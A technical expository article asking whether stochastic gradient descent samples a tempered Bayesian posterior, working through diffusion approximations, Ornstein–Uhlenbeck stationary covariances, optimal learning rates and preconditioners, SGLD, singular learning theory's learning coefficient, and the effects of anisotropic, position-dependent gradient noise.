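# Does stochastic gradient descent sample a Bayesian posterior? Stationary distributions, Gibbs posteriors and singular learning theory

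## What are the two distributions being compared?

People train almost all neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a short step in a direction that reduces the error on a small random batch of examples. Each run produces one set of weights. Bayesian learning instead starts from a probability distribution over all possible weights and reweights it by how well each setting explains the data. The result is another distribution, the posterior, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network.

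Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory (SLT) is a set of theorems about the posterior in models where different weights can give the same predictions, as in neural networks. The theorems describe which regions of weight space the posterior favours as data accumulate, and how well its predictions generalise to new data. Researchers would like to apply them to networks trained by SGD, but it is unclear whether this is justified. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey written for mathematicians, describes the theory as exact for Bayesian learning but "not directly" so for SGD. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) likewise reports that the theory has been verified for Bayesian learning in small models, and describes its relation to SGD as a conjecture.

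People hope to connect SGD to Bayesian inference because SGD is random too. If the learning rate stays constant, the weights keep fluctuating after the loss has stopped falling, and their distribution may become stationary, meaning that further training steps leave it unchanged. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) note in their review for physicists, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, that others have argued from this that SGD approximately samples the posterior. Whether it does depends on how SGD's stationary distribution compares with the posterior.

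### The posterior, and what singular learning theory adds

Take n training examples x_1, …, x_n and a model that gives example x the probability p(x | w) when its weights are w, a vector of d numbers. The training loss is the average negative log-probability:

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | w)

The prior φ(w) is a density that encodes which weights are plausible before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability of the whole sample, which is exp(−nL_n(w)). A tempered posterior has one extra parameter, the inverse temperature β:

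p_β(w) ∝ φ(w) exp(−nβL_n(w))

At β = 1, the tempered posterior is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. At β = 0 it is the prior, and as β grows the distribution concentrates on the weights that fit the sample best. Physicists call the exponential form a Gibbs distribution, in which low-loss states are more probable and the temperature determines by how much. The claim that SGD samples "a tempered posterior" therefore specifies the form of its distribution but not the value of β.

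Classical statistics assumes that the loss rises quadratically in every direction around its minimum, so all eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, are positive. Neural networks routinely break this assumption. In an example from Levine, if one column of a weight matrix is zero, the corresponding row of the matrix before it can change freely without affecting the output. The loss is then flat along those directions, and the minimum is degenerate, meaning that at least one Hessian eigenvalue is zero.

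Watanabe's theory measures degeneracy by volume. Let K(w) be the amount by which the expected loss on new data at w exceeds its lowest possible value, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weights with K(w) ≤ ε. For real-analytic K (functions that equal their own Taylor series), this volume shrinks as ε goes to 0 according to

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the integer m is its multiplicity. A quadratic bowl in d dimensions has radius of order √ε, hence volume of order ε^(d/2), hence λ = d/2 and m = 1. Degeneracy lowers λ, because more weights are then almost as good as the best. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, give the two-weight loss w₁²w₂⁴, for which λ is 1/4, where a bowl with two weights would have 1. They also offer a reading of λ in bits: halving an already small tolerance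 ε costs about λ further bits to specify the weights. For the loss a²b², whose minima form two crossing lines, λ is 1/2 and m is 2, so that a logarithm enters the volume. If one counts only the volume in a small neighbourhood of a single minimum, the exponent is the local learning coefficient (LLC) of that minimum.

What connects volume to Bayesian learning is the free energy,

F_n = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)) dw,

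the negative logarithm of the probability that the model, prior included, assigned to the sample. Watanabe proved, under conditions that include a real-analytic loss, that for large n

F_n = nL_n(w0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1)

where w0 is a minimum of K and O_p(1) stands for a random remainder that stays bounded in probability. A rough argument shows where the second term comes from. After one takes out the factor exp(−nL_n(w0)), the integrand is close to exp(−nK(w)), which is negligible unless K(w) is of order 1/n or less. The integral is then roughly the volume of the weights that meet this condition, V(1/n), which is of order n^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is λ log n. In a regular model the same term is (d/2) log n, the familiar price of half a log n per parameter.

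The formula also holds for each region separately, with that region's λ and m, so it can be used to compare regions. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) notes that a posterior sample lands in the basin of a minimum with probability proportional to the integral of the posterior over that basin. A basin with lower free energy therefore gets more of the posterior.

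A model with a single weight shows the size of the effect. Suppose it has two minima with equally low loss and equal prior density. With w measured from each minimum, K(w) = w² near the first and K(w) = w⁴ near the second. The weights with K(w) below ε fill an interval of length 2ε^(1/2) around the first and 2ε^(1/4) around the second. At ε = 10⁻⁶ the lengths are 0.002 and 0.063. So λ is 1/2 at the quadratic minimum and 1/4 at the quartic one, and the free energies differ by (1/4) log n. The posterior therefore puts about n^(1/4) times as much mass near the flatter, quartic minimum, or roughly 32 times as much with a million examples. The remainder in the formula normally leaves a constant factor undetermined, but here the integrals of exp(−nw²) and exp(−nw⁴) have closed forms, √π n^(−1/2) and 2Γ(5/4) n^(−1/4), so the constant is 1.02.

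This preference grows slowly with n (at ten thousand examples it is 10 to 1), and a small difference in loss can override it. If the flatter minimum had a training loss higher by δ, its posterior weight would be multiplied by exp(−nδ), and at n = 10⁶ a δ of 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ per example cancels the advantage. In a tempered posterior, nβ replaces n, and at β = 1/log n, the value SLT researchers use when sampling to estimate λ, the odds fall to about 17 to 1. A sampler with the right form but the wrong temperature would therefore still favour the flatter minimum, but by the wrong amount.

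### SGD as a noisy descent

Write ℓ_i(w) for the loss on example i and, in the equations of SGD, L(w) for the training loss L_n(w). Practitioners often add weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, and the penalty then plays the part of a Gaussian prior. At step k SGD draws a minibatch B_k of S examples at random and updates

w_(k+1) = w_k − (η/S) Σ_{i in B_k} ∇ℓ_i(w_k)

with learning rate η. Averaged over the possible draws, the minibatch gradient equals the full gradient ∇L(w_k). The update therefore splits into a deterministic step and noise:

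w_(k+1) = w_k − η∇L(w_k) + (η/√S) ζ_k

where ζ_k has mean zero and covariance C(w_k). This matrix, the gradient noise covariance, measures how much the gradients of single examples disagree at w. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, write it as

C(w) = (1/n) Σ ∇ℓ_i(w) ∇ℓ_i(w)ᵀ − ∇L(w) ∇L(w)ᵀ

for minibatches drawn with replacement. Drawing without replacement multiplies the noise covariance by about 1 − S/n, which is close to 1 for the usual small batches and falls to 0 when the batch is the whole training set. The matrix depends on the data, the architecture and the current weights, and on neither η nor S. If all examples have the same gradient at some w, the noise there is zero.

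To get from the discrete update to a diffusion, count each step as η units of time. One unit then holds 1/η steps. Over that unit the deterministic parts add up to −∇L(w), and the noise covariances, each η²C/S, add up to ηC/S. With the noise temperature T = η/S this gives the stochastic differential equation

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(T C(w)) dW

in which W is standard Brownian motion, a source of independent Gaussian increments, and the square root is a matrix square root. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, justify the Gaussian increments by the central limit theorem, since the minibatch gradient is an average of S independent draws, and they replace the difference equation by the differential one on the ground that η or the gradients are small. As *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) specifies,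 the equation takes its Itô reading: the noise strength at each instant is the one at the weights before the move. That matches SGD, which computes its gradient before it steps.

Instead of following one path, one can follow the density ρ(w, t) of many. It obeys the Fokker–Planck equation

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·[ ρ∇L + (T/2) ∇·(Cρ) ]

where ∇· is the divergence, which acts on the matrix Cρ column by column. The first term in the bracket moves probability downhill. The second spreads it out, faster in the directions and places where C is large. A stationary distribution is a density for which the right-hand side is zero everywhere. That condition allows probability to keep circulating, provided that as much flows into each region as flows out.

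The stationary density of this equation depends on both the loss and C(w), while the tempered posterior depends only on the loss and the prior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a study of networks that begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training data, treats the stationary distribution of SGD with small steps and small batches as a tempered posterior, assuming that the noise covariance varies slowly with the weights. But even if C varies slowly, the noise can still be stronger in some directions than in others. The noise in plain SGD depends on the data, whereas stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction, scaled so that for small steps the stationary density is the desired posterior.

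The standard guarantee that the diffusion approximates SGD covers only a limited time. *On the diffusion approximation of nonconvex stochastic gradient descent* (2017) proves that averages of smooth functions of the weights under SGD and the diffusion agree to within order η for a number of steps up to a constant divided by η. But a stationary distribution describes behavior over unlimited time, and *Uniform-in-Time Weak Error Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithms via Diffusion Approximation* (2019) identifies the finite interval as a serious limit on what the diffusion equation can show about SGD. *On uniform-in-time diffusion approximation for stochastic gradient descent* (2022) removes the time limit for losses that are strongly convex on average, which network losses are not.

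The diffusion's error can be calculated exactly for a one-dimensional quadratic loss. For a loss (h/2)w² and Gaussian gradient noise of variance σ², *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) derives the discrete algorithm's stationary variance as ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)), valid when ηh is between 0 and 2. The diffusion gives ησ²/(2h). This is about 5 per cent too low at ηh = 0.1 and half the true variance at ηh = 1. As ηh approaches 2, the true variance grows without bound. The correction depends on η and the curvature h, but not on the batch size S. Raising η and S in proportion leaves T and the diffusion unchanged but changes the true variance. This fits a remark in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization* (2021) that the simple dependence on T fails once the learning rate is large enough, even if T is small.

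Chaudhari and Soatto assume that a unique stationary distribution exists. Zhang, Mao and Mukherjee (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima*, prove this for the discrete algorithm at small learning rates on convex losses with a single minimum. Their result applies directly to the example of w² and w⁴. Around a quadratic minimum, the weights spread over a distance of order η^(1/2), with a Gaussian shape in the limit of small η. Around a quartic one, they spread over a distance of order η^(1/4) and the limit is not Gaussian, provided that the noise does not vanish at the minimum. The posterior widths in the same two cases are of order n^(−1/2) and n^(−1/4), so the exponents agree. The upper bound that Zhang and colleagues obtain on the time needed to settle into the stationary distribution grows from order 1/η steps at the quadratic minimum to order 1/η³ at the quartic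 one. At η = 0.01, this is an increase from a hundred steps to a million, up to constants, though the actual time may be much shorter.

### Three things called the distribution of SGD

Writers use "the distribution of SGD" for three objects, and evidence about one of them often gets quoted as evidence about another.

One distribution is that of the weights SGD visits during a single long run. Mandt and colleagues treat constant-rate SGD as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one, and collect the weights it visits after it gets near an optimum. The stationary distribution of the diffusion is a model of how these weights are distributed.

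Another is the distribution of final weights across many training runs, each stopped after the same number of steps. This is closest to practice, where a laboratory trains a network once and keeps the result. The laboratory usually lowers the learning rate towards zero during training, so no stationary state at a constant rate applies. The distribution of final weights also depends on what varies between the runs. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) reports that networks with different random initialisations reliably end in different basins of the loss. If the runs share their early training and differ only in the order of the batches afterwards, a straight line between their final weights tends not to pass through high loss.

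The remaining object is a distribution over functions. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard 2020) defines P_SGD(f | D) as the probability that training on a data set D produces a network that computes the function f. It compares this with P_B(f | D), the probability that randomly sampled weights compute f, conditional on D. Both probabilities group together all weights that compute f, wherever they are in weight space.

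The two-minimum example distinguishes all three. If a high barrier separates the quadratic minimum from the quartic one, a run that enters the quadratic well stays there for a time that typically grows exponentially with the barrier's height. During that time, its iterates might match the posterior within that well perfectly but would give no information about the other well. If a thousand runs start from random weights and half of the starting points lead to each well, about 500 runs end at each minimum, whereas the posterior would put about 970 at the quartic one and 30 at the quadratic. The endpoints therefore disagree badly with the posterior, even though the iterates agree with it locally. The functions can still agree. If the model can represent the true source of the data, both minima have K = 0 and give the same predictions, so the thousand networks compute nearly the same functions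 as posterior samples.

If endpoint weights had exactly the posterior's distribution, the functions they compute would also be distributed as under the posterior, because the weights determine the function. A match between the distributions of functions doesn't imply a match between the distributions of weights, because many different weights can compute the same function. Similar training loss doesn't imply similar functions either. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) reviews experiments in which a path of nearly constant low loss connects two trained networks, and reports preliminary evidence that the function changes considerably along the path.

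SLT complicates the comparison further because its learning coefficient is a property of K, the expected loss on new data, while SGD runs on the loss of one fixed sample. The limits also differ, since SLT's theorems take n to infinity and the theory of SGD's stationary distribution takes η to zero. In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) studies how a diffusion with equal noise in every direction moves among degenerate minima, and says that rigorously connecting these two limits is an open problem.

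## When does SGD sample a Bayesian posterior?

Near a minimum where the loss is quadratic and the noise covariance is constant, the diffusion's stationary distribution is a tempered posterior if and only if the gradient noise is equally strong in every direction. This follows from a derivation by Mandt and colleagues, who wanted to use plain SGD, with a suitable learning rate, as an approximate sampler that needs little computation. *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2016) had presented a first version a year earlier and proved the same theorem about the learning rate.

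### The Gaussian approximation

The derivation rests on four assumptions:

- The gradient noise is Gaussian.
- Its covariance C is the same throughout the region that the weights visit.
- The learning rate is small enough for the diffusion to stand in for the discrete updates.
- In that region the loss is L(w) = ½ wᵀHw, with w measured from the minimum and a Hessian H that is positive definite, so that all its eigenvalues are positive.

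The assumption of constant covariance is reasonable if η is small, because the weights then stay close to the minimum. The quadratic form is reasonable in a deep basin, which the weights rarely leave. Under these assumptions the diffusion becomes

dw = −Hw dt + √(TC) dW

Mathematicians call this an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. It has a linear pull towards the minimum and random kicks whose strength never changes, and its stationary distribution is a Gaussian centred on the minimum. To find the covariance Σ of that Gaussian, follow the average of wwᵀ over a short time dt. The pull changes it by −(HΣ + ΣH)dt and the kicks add TC dt. In the stationary state these two changes cancel:

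HΣ + ΣH = TC

Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue h_i, the variance is therefore T C_ii/(2h_i), where C_ii is the noise variance in that direction. The distribution is wider in directions with stronger noise or lower curvature.

The posterior in the same region is proportional to exp(−nL), if L includes the weight decay that acts as the prior. It is also Gaussian, with covariance (nH)⁻¹, or (nβH)⁻¹ at inverse temperature β. Substituting Σ = (nβH)⁻¹ into the equation gives TC = (2/(nβ)) I, so C must be a multiple of the identity matrix I. If it is not, no learning rate or batch size will make the two distributions equal.

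Negrea, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Statistical Inference via Large-Sample Asymptotics*, later justified the approximation more rigorously. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the path of SGD around a local optimum converges to that of an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process as the sample grows and the learning rate shrinks with it. Their proof does not require the model to include the distribution that generated the data.

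### The best learning rate and the best preconditioner

If an exact match is impossible, one can still ask which learning rate comes closest. Mandt and colleagues measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(q‖f), the average of log(q/f) over samples from q, where q is SGD's stationary distribution and f is the posterior. It is zero only if the two agree. For these Gaussians, with d weights,

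KL(q‖f) = ½ [ n Tr(HΣ) − log det(nH) − log det Σ − d ]

Taking the trace of the covariance equation gives Tr(HΣ) = (T/2) Tr C. The equation also shows that Σ is T times a matrix that does not depend on η or S, so log det Σ is d log T plus a constant. What remains to minimise is

(nT/4) Tr C − (d/2) log T

and setting its derivative to zero gives T* = 2d/(n Tr C), or

η* = 2dS / (n Tr C)

At this learning rate, n Tr(HΣ) equals d. The ratio of SGD's variance to the posterior's along eigenvector i is n h_i Σ_ii, so the average of these ratios is one, although individual ratios can be far from one.

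More freedom comes from a preconditioner, a positive definite matrix P that replaces the single learning rate, so that the update is −P times the minibatch gradient. The covariance equation is then PHΣ + ΣHP = PCP/S. With

P* = (2S/n) C⁻¹

the right-hand side equals 2P*/n, and Σ = (nH)⁻¹ solves the equation exactly. The preconditioner takes smaller steps in the directions where gradients are noisier, by just the amount that makes the noise and the pull scale together. If P has to be diagonal, the best entries are 2S/(n C_kk), and the match is in general only approximate.

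P* is infeasible to compute for a large network. C has d² entries, and because it is built from the deviations of n gradients from their mean, its rank is at most n − 1. C⁻¹ therefore does not exist when the network has more weights than training examples. Mandt and colleagues assume that C has full rank and suggest adding a very small amount of isotropic noise to ensure this.

Momentum does not correct the shape of the covariance. In momentum SGD, each step keeps a fraction 1 − μ of the previous step, and the covariance equation becomes HΣ + ΣH = (T/μ)C. With the common setting 1 − μ = 0.9, μ is 0.1 and every variance is ten times as large as without momentum, but the ratios between variances in different directions stay the same.

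### The experiments of Mandt and colleagues

The tests used models with few weights on three public data sets: linear regression on wine ratings (4,898 examples, 11 features, batches of 100), linear regression on protein structures (45,730 examples, 8 features, batches of 100), and logistic regression on skin-colour data (245,057 examples, 3 features, batches of 10,000). For each method, the team fitted a Gaussian to the weights visited and computed its KL divergence from a Gaussian approximation of the posterior. SGLD ran at the largest stable constant rate.

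| Method | Wine | Protein | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD at η* | 18.7 | 1000.9 | 0.471 |
| SGD, diagonal preconditioner | 14.0 | 678.4 | 0.921 |
| SGD, full preconditioner | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.005 |
| SGLD, constant rate | 2.9 | 4.5 | 0.905 |

The full preconditioner brought SGD close to the posterior on all three data sets, as the theory predicts. The covariance of the visited weights also agreed well with the solution of the covariance equation.

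Two entries fit the theory less well. On the skin data, the best diagonal preconditioner does worse than a single learning rate, which should never happen because a single learning rate is a special case of a diagonal preconditioner. The protein figure for plain SGD is also too large to be the KL(q‖f) that the theory predicts at η*. The divergence there reduces to −½ log det(nHΣ), which with eight weights would reach 1,000 only if the variance ratios were around e⁻²⁵⁰. Either SGD spread much more widely than predicted in some direction, or the figure is the reverse divergence, KL(f‖q), which is much larger than KL(q‖f) when q is too narrow.

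Mandt and colleagues concluded that the preconditioner matters more than the artificial noise that samplers such as SGLD add. Their figures only partly support this, because SGLD without a preconditioner came far closer to the posterior than plain SGD on the wine and protein datasets. All three problems are convex regressions with a single minimum, so the results are evidence about the Gaussian approximation in easy cases and do not carry over to neural networks.

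### A well-specified model gives a round cloud

Suppose that the model contains the true source of the data and that n is large. A standard identity of statistics then says that, at the true weights, the covariance of the single-example gradients equals the Hessian of the expected loss. Both are the Fisher information matrix. Setting C = H in the covariance equation gives

Σ = (T/2) I

In the setting where Bayesian statistics works best, SGD's stationary distribution has the same width in every direction, regardless of curvature. Steeper directions have a stronger pull toward the minimum but also more gradient noise, and the two effects cancel. The posterior has covariance (nH)⁻¹, so it is narrow in steep directions and wide in flat ones.

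Suppose H = C = diag(1, 100), n = 1000 and S = 10. The posterior variance is 10⁻³ in the flat direction and 10⁻⁵ in the steep one. Since Tr C = 101, the best learning rate is η* = 40/101,000, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴, which gives SGD a variance of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ in both directions. This is about 1.98 times the posterior variance in the steep direction and 0.02 times in the flat one, and the two ratios average to one. Discretisation has little effect here, since ηh is at most 0.04 and the true variance exceeds the diffusion's by at most about 2 per cent.

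Raising the learning rate reduces the error in the flat direction but increases it in the steep one. Matching the posterior variance in the flat direction would require η = 0.02, but then ηh = 2 in the steep direction and the discrete algorithm becomes unstable. The optimal learning rate also depends on the order of the arguments in the KL divergence. Minimising KL(f‖q) gives η ≈ 0.01, for which the diffusion gives a variance of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ in both directions. This is half the posterior variance in the flat direction and fifty times the posterior variance in the steep one. The preconditioner P* = diag(0.02, 0.0002) gives the correct variance in both directions.

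The tutorial *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior* correctly finds that the cloud of SGD iterates is round, although its formula for the covariance omits the learning rate. It then equates this round Gaussian with a Gibbs distribution, exp(−L/temperature), which is correct only if H is a multiple of the identity. The tutorial's regular model doesn't meet this condition. It fits the mean and log standard deviation of a normal distribution, for which H is approximately diag(1, 2). At the learning rate the tutorial recommends, SGD's variance is therefore right for the mean but about twice what it should be for the log standard deviation. The tutorial's plots seem to confirm its claim, but this error is easy to overlook in a smoothed histogram.

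Averaging SGD's iterates can restore the covariance's dependence on curvature. In a steep direction, SGD's position soon becomes nearly independent of where it was a few steps earlier, so an average over many steps varies little. In a flat direction, successive positions are nearly the same, so averaging reduces the variance less. For C = H, the average of M successive iterates has covariance close to H⁻¹/(SM) once M is large enough. If M = n/S, which is one pass through the data, this is the posterior covariance. Mandt and colleagues inferred that, under favourable conditions, one pass yields one posterior sample.

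Negrea and colleagues reject that conclusion, because the terms it neglects are not small over a single pass. According to the formula that Mandt and colleagues themselves derived, the averaged variance in a direction of curvature h is the posterior's multiplied by

1 − (1 − e⁻ˣ)/x, with x = ηhn/S

This factor is close to one only if x is large. In the example, no stable learning rate makes x larger than 2 in the flat direction, so the averaged variance there is at most 57 per cent of the posterior's. More data increases x only if η/S shrinks more slowly than 1/n. At η*, η/S is proportional to 1/n, so x does not depend on n.

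### Isotropic noise and the temperature of SGD

If C = cI for some constant c, SGD does sample a tempered posterior, and the result no longer requires a quadratic loss. In the Fokker–Planck equation the flow of probability is then zero everywhere if ρ∇L + (cT/2)∇ρ = 0. The solution is

ρ(w) ∝ exp(−2L(w)/(cT))

for any smooth loss for which this density has a finite integral. Comparison with exp(−nβL) gives the inverse temperature:

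β = 2/(ncT) = 2S/(ncη)

The ordinary posterior, β = 1, requires η = 2S/(nc), which matches the formula for η* when Tr C = cd. If L includes weight decay, β tempers the prior as well as the likelihood, so the density is φ(w)^β exp(−nβL_n(w)). The tempered posterior of SLT differs because it tempers only the likelihood.

The product nβ equals 2S/(cη), which does not depend on n, so SGD with a fixed learning rate and batch size does not become more concentrated as data accumulate, whereas a Bayesian posterior does. For example, if n = 50,000, S = 100, η = 0.1 and c = 1, then β is 0.04 and SGD behaves like a Bayesian posterior based on 2,000 examples. With a million examples, nβ is still 2,000. In the earlier comparison of the minima w² and w⁴, the posterior odds at a million examples were 32 to 1 in favor of the quartic minimum. For SGD with this isotropic noise, the odds would be about 7 to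 1, however large the data set.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, by Smith and Le, popularised the idea that SGD has a temperature. They wrote the diffusion for the summed loss and found that a "noise scale" g ≈ nη/S, which is nT here, sets the strength of the fluctuations. If the gradient covariance were constant and proportional to the identity, SGD would be Langevin dynamics, the standard diffusion for sampling a Gibbs distribution, at a temperature proportional to g. Smith and Le state this condition and acknowledge that real minibatch noise doesn't meet it, since the noise is neither isotropic nor independent of the weights. They applied the Bayesian picture to SGD anyway because earlier experiments had found that small batches steer training away from sharp minima, as isotropic noise would.

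In their 2017 experiments, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 800 units on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size, and the best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude. This shows that the ratio η/S matters, but not that the noise is isotropic, because η and S enter the diffusion only through T, whatever the form of C(w), so any noise would give the same scaling. With more than about 20,000 training images, the best batch size was also proportional to n, so the best T fell as 1/n. This result is closer to the Bayesian reading, because it corresponds to a fixed β in the isotropic formula. But they measured these accuracies after a fixed 10,000 steps and did not check that the weights had reached a stationary distribution.

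### SGLD adds the missing noise

If the noise of SGD has the wrong shape, one can drown it in noise of the right shape. This is the idea of SGLD, which Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, introduced. For a step on the average loss, with g_k as the minibatch gradient, the update is

w_(k+1) = w_k − η_k g_k + √(2η_k/n) ξ_k

where ξ_k is a fresh vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. Without minibatch noise and for small steps, this would be the isotropic diffusion of the last formula with cT = 2/n, whose stationary density is exp(−nL).

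The minibatch noise remains, but it shrinks faster than the injected noise as the learning rate η falls. In one step the injected noise has variance 2η/n in each direction, while the minibatch noise has covariance η²C/S. The ratio of the second to the first is nηC/(2S), which goes to 0 with η. Welling and Teh therefore decay the learning rate so that the steps sum to infinity, which lets the weights travel any distance, but their squares have a finite sum. Early in a run the minibatch noise dominates and the algorithm behaves like SGD. Later the injected noise dominates, and the error from discrete steps also vanishes. They recommend collecting samples only once the largest eigenvalue of nηC/(2S) is far below one.

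For isotropic gradient noise, this ratio equals one when η = 2S/(nc). At that learning rate, plain SGD samples the posterior, and the minibatches produce as much noise as SGLD would inject.

Welling and Teh tested SGLD on a model with two weights and 100 data points, whose posterior had two separate peaks. Using single-example batches, they ran it for 10,000 passes through the data and recovered the posterior accurately, including both peaks. Their proof of convergence was informal. *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (2014) calls it an intuitive argument and analyses the algorithm with decreasing step sizes in detail.

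As the steps shrink, however, the sampler moves ever more slowly, so in practice people usually keep the step fixed. Near a quadratic minimum the remaining error is easy to find. The covariance equation becomes

HΣ + ΣH = (2/n) I + TC

and because it is linear in Σ, its solution is the posterior covariance plus the covariance that plain SGD would have at the same T. Fixed-step SGLD therefore spreads too widely. In the example with H = C = diag(1, 100), a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ adds 2 × 10⁻⁵ to both variances. That is an error of 2 per cent in the flat direction, but in the steep direction the variance is three times what it should be. At η = 10⁻⁵ the error in the steep direction is only 5 per cent, but the weights then need about 1/(ηh) = 100,000 steps, or a thousand passes through the data, to forget their position in the flat direction.

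The error grows in relative terms with the size of the data set. *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Brosse, Moulines and Durmus, 2018) studies strongly convex losses with η fixed while n increases. The posterior's covariance shrinks as 1/n, but that of SGLD levels off at a positive value because the term TC does not contain n. The distance between the stationary distributions of SGLD and plain SGD shrinks at order n^(−1/2). In simulated logistic regressions with 100 to 100,000 examples, the distance between the average of the sampled weights and the optimum fell as 1/n for Langevin dynamics with full gradients, but levelled off for SGLD and SGD.

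The remedies Brosse and colleagues discuss all reduce gradient noise. One is to use smaller steps or larger batches, so that η/S falls as 1/n. Another is to subtract from each example's gradient that example's gradient at a fixed point near the optimum, which removes most of the noise for strongly convex losses.

The review *Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) gives the mean squared error of an estimated posterior average, after K steps of size h, as order h² + 1/(hK). The first term comes from bias and, for fixed h, does not shrink as K grows. The best h for a given K is of order K^(−1/3), which gives a root mean squared error of order K^(−1/3), compared with K^(−1/2) for independent samples. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) notes that the constant in such bounds depends on the size of the data set.

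### Where the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue

Three of the four assumptions can hold approximately if the learning rate is small and the batches are large. The fourth, that H is positive definite, is false at a degenerate minimum for every learning rate.

Let u be a direction with Hu = 0. Multiplying the covariance equation by u from both sides gives 0 = T uᵀCu. If there is any noise along u, no stationary covariance exists. In the quadratic approximation, no force pulls the weights back along u, so their variance in that direction grows by T uᵀCu per unit of time. If there is no noise along u, the equation holds for any variance along u and so doesn't determine it. A well-specified model falls into this second case because C = H at the minimum, so the noise there vanishes in exactly the directions in which the loss is flat.

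The quadratic approximation's posterior covariance, (nH)⁻¹, does not exist at such a minimum either, though the posterior may be well behaved. For K(w) = w⁴, the posterior's width depends on the quartic term, which the approximation omits. The formula for η* still gives a value because it contains only Tr C, but the divergence that η* was meant to minimise is undefined.

The Gibbs density for isotropic noise still holds at a degenerate minimum, because its derivation doesn't use H. So the known argument that SGD samples the posterior there requires the noise to be isotropic and constant.

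## What does uneven, position-dependent noise do to the stationary distribution?

Minibatch noise varies with direction and with the current weights. This can separate SGD's stationary distribution from a tempered posterior in two ways. The density may follow a potential other than the loss, so that the most probable weights are not the ones with the lowest loss. The stationary state may also carry a probability current, meaning that the weights keep circulating in a preferred direction even though their density no longer changes. The potential can differ from the loss without any current, and with a single weight there is never a current.

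### One weight

On a line, a stationary current has to be the same everywhere. Since no probability escapes at infinity, it is zero, and the Fokker–Planck equation reduces to

ρL′ + (T/2)(Cρ)′ = 0

Dividing by Cρ gives (log Cρ)′ = −(2/T)L′/C, and therefore

ρ(w) ∝ (1/C(w)) exp(−(2/T) ∫ L′(w)/C(w) dw)

If C is constant, this is the Gibbs density of the previous section. If C varies, the factor 1/C puts extra probability where the noise is weak, because weights leave such places slowly. The integral also divides the slope L′ by C, so the same rise in loss is harder to climb where the noise is weak. The peaks of the density lie where L′ = −(T/2)C′. For small T, they are shifted from the minima of the loss toward weaker noise, by a distance proportional to T.

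Linear regression with one weight v and loss (vx − y)² gives a case one can solve completely. Let x be standard normal and y independent noise of variance σ², so that the best weight is 0, and let every step use fresh examples. The expected loss is L(v) = v² + σ². The gradient on one example is 2x(vx − y), with mean 2v and mean square 4(3v² + σ²), because the average of x⁴ is 3. Subtracting the squared mean leaves

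C(v) = 4(2v² + σ²)

The noise grows with v because the error of a wrong weight depends on the size of x, which differs from example to example. The integral of L′/C is (1/8) log(2v² + σ²), so

p(v) ∝ (2v² + σ²)^(−1−1/(4T))

This density has the shape of Student's t-distribution with 1 + 1/(2T) degrees of freedom. The exponent in its formula is −3.5 at T = 0.1 and −26 at T = 0.01. Its tails follow a power law, whereas a Gaussian model of y with a flat or Gaussian prior has a Gaussian posterior at every temperature.

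How much this matters depends on what one wants to know. The variance is Tσ²/(1 − 2T), whereas constant noise of the strength found at the minimum would give Tσ². The difference is 2 per cent at T = 0.01 and 25 per cent at T = 0.1, and from T = 1/2 the variance is infinite. In the tails the error is far larger. At T = 0.1 the probability that v is more than 2σ from the minimum is 4.5 × 10⁻⁴, and the Gaussian with constant noise gives 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The discrete algorithm loses its finite variance even sooner, at η + 2T = 1, which for batches of one example means T = 1/3. (Heavy tails in networks are a matter for the next section.)

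If σ = 0, the model can fit every example exactly and the noise vanishes at the minimum. The formula's integral then diverges near v = 0, and the diffusion converges to the minimum. A posterior based on finitely many examples would still have positive width.

Position-dependent noise also changes how probability mass is divided between minima. Suppose two wells have the same shape and depth, with a barrier of height 0.05 between them, and C is 2 in the left well and 1 in the right. A posterior with a flat prior gives them equal mass. At T = 0.01, the integral multiplies Cρ by e⁻⁵ on the way up from the left minimum and by e¹⁰ on the way down to the right one. After allowing for the factor 1/C and the width of the distribution in each well, the right well holds about 210 times as much mass as the left. With a barrier twice as high, the ratio would be about 31,000. Unlike the posterior masses,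 which depend only on the loss inside the wells, SGD's also depend on the loss and the noise along the route between them.

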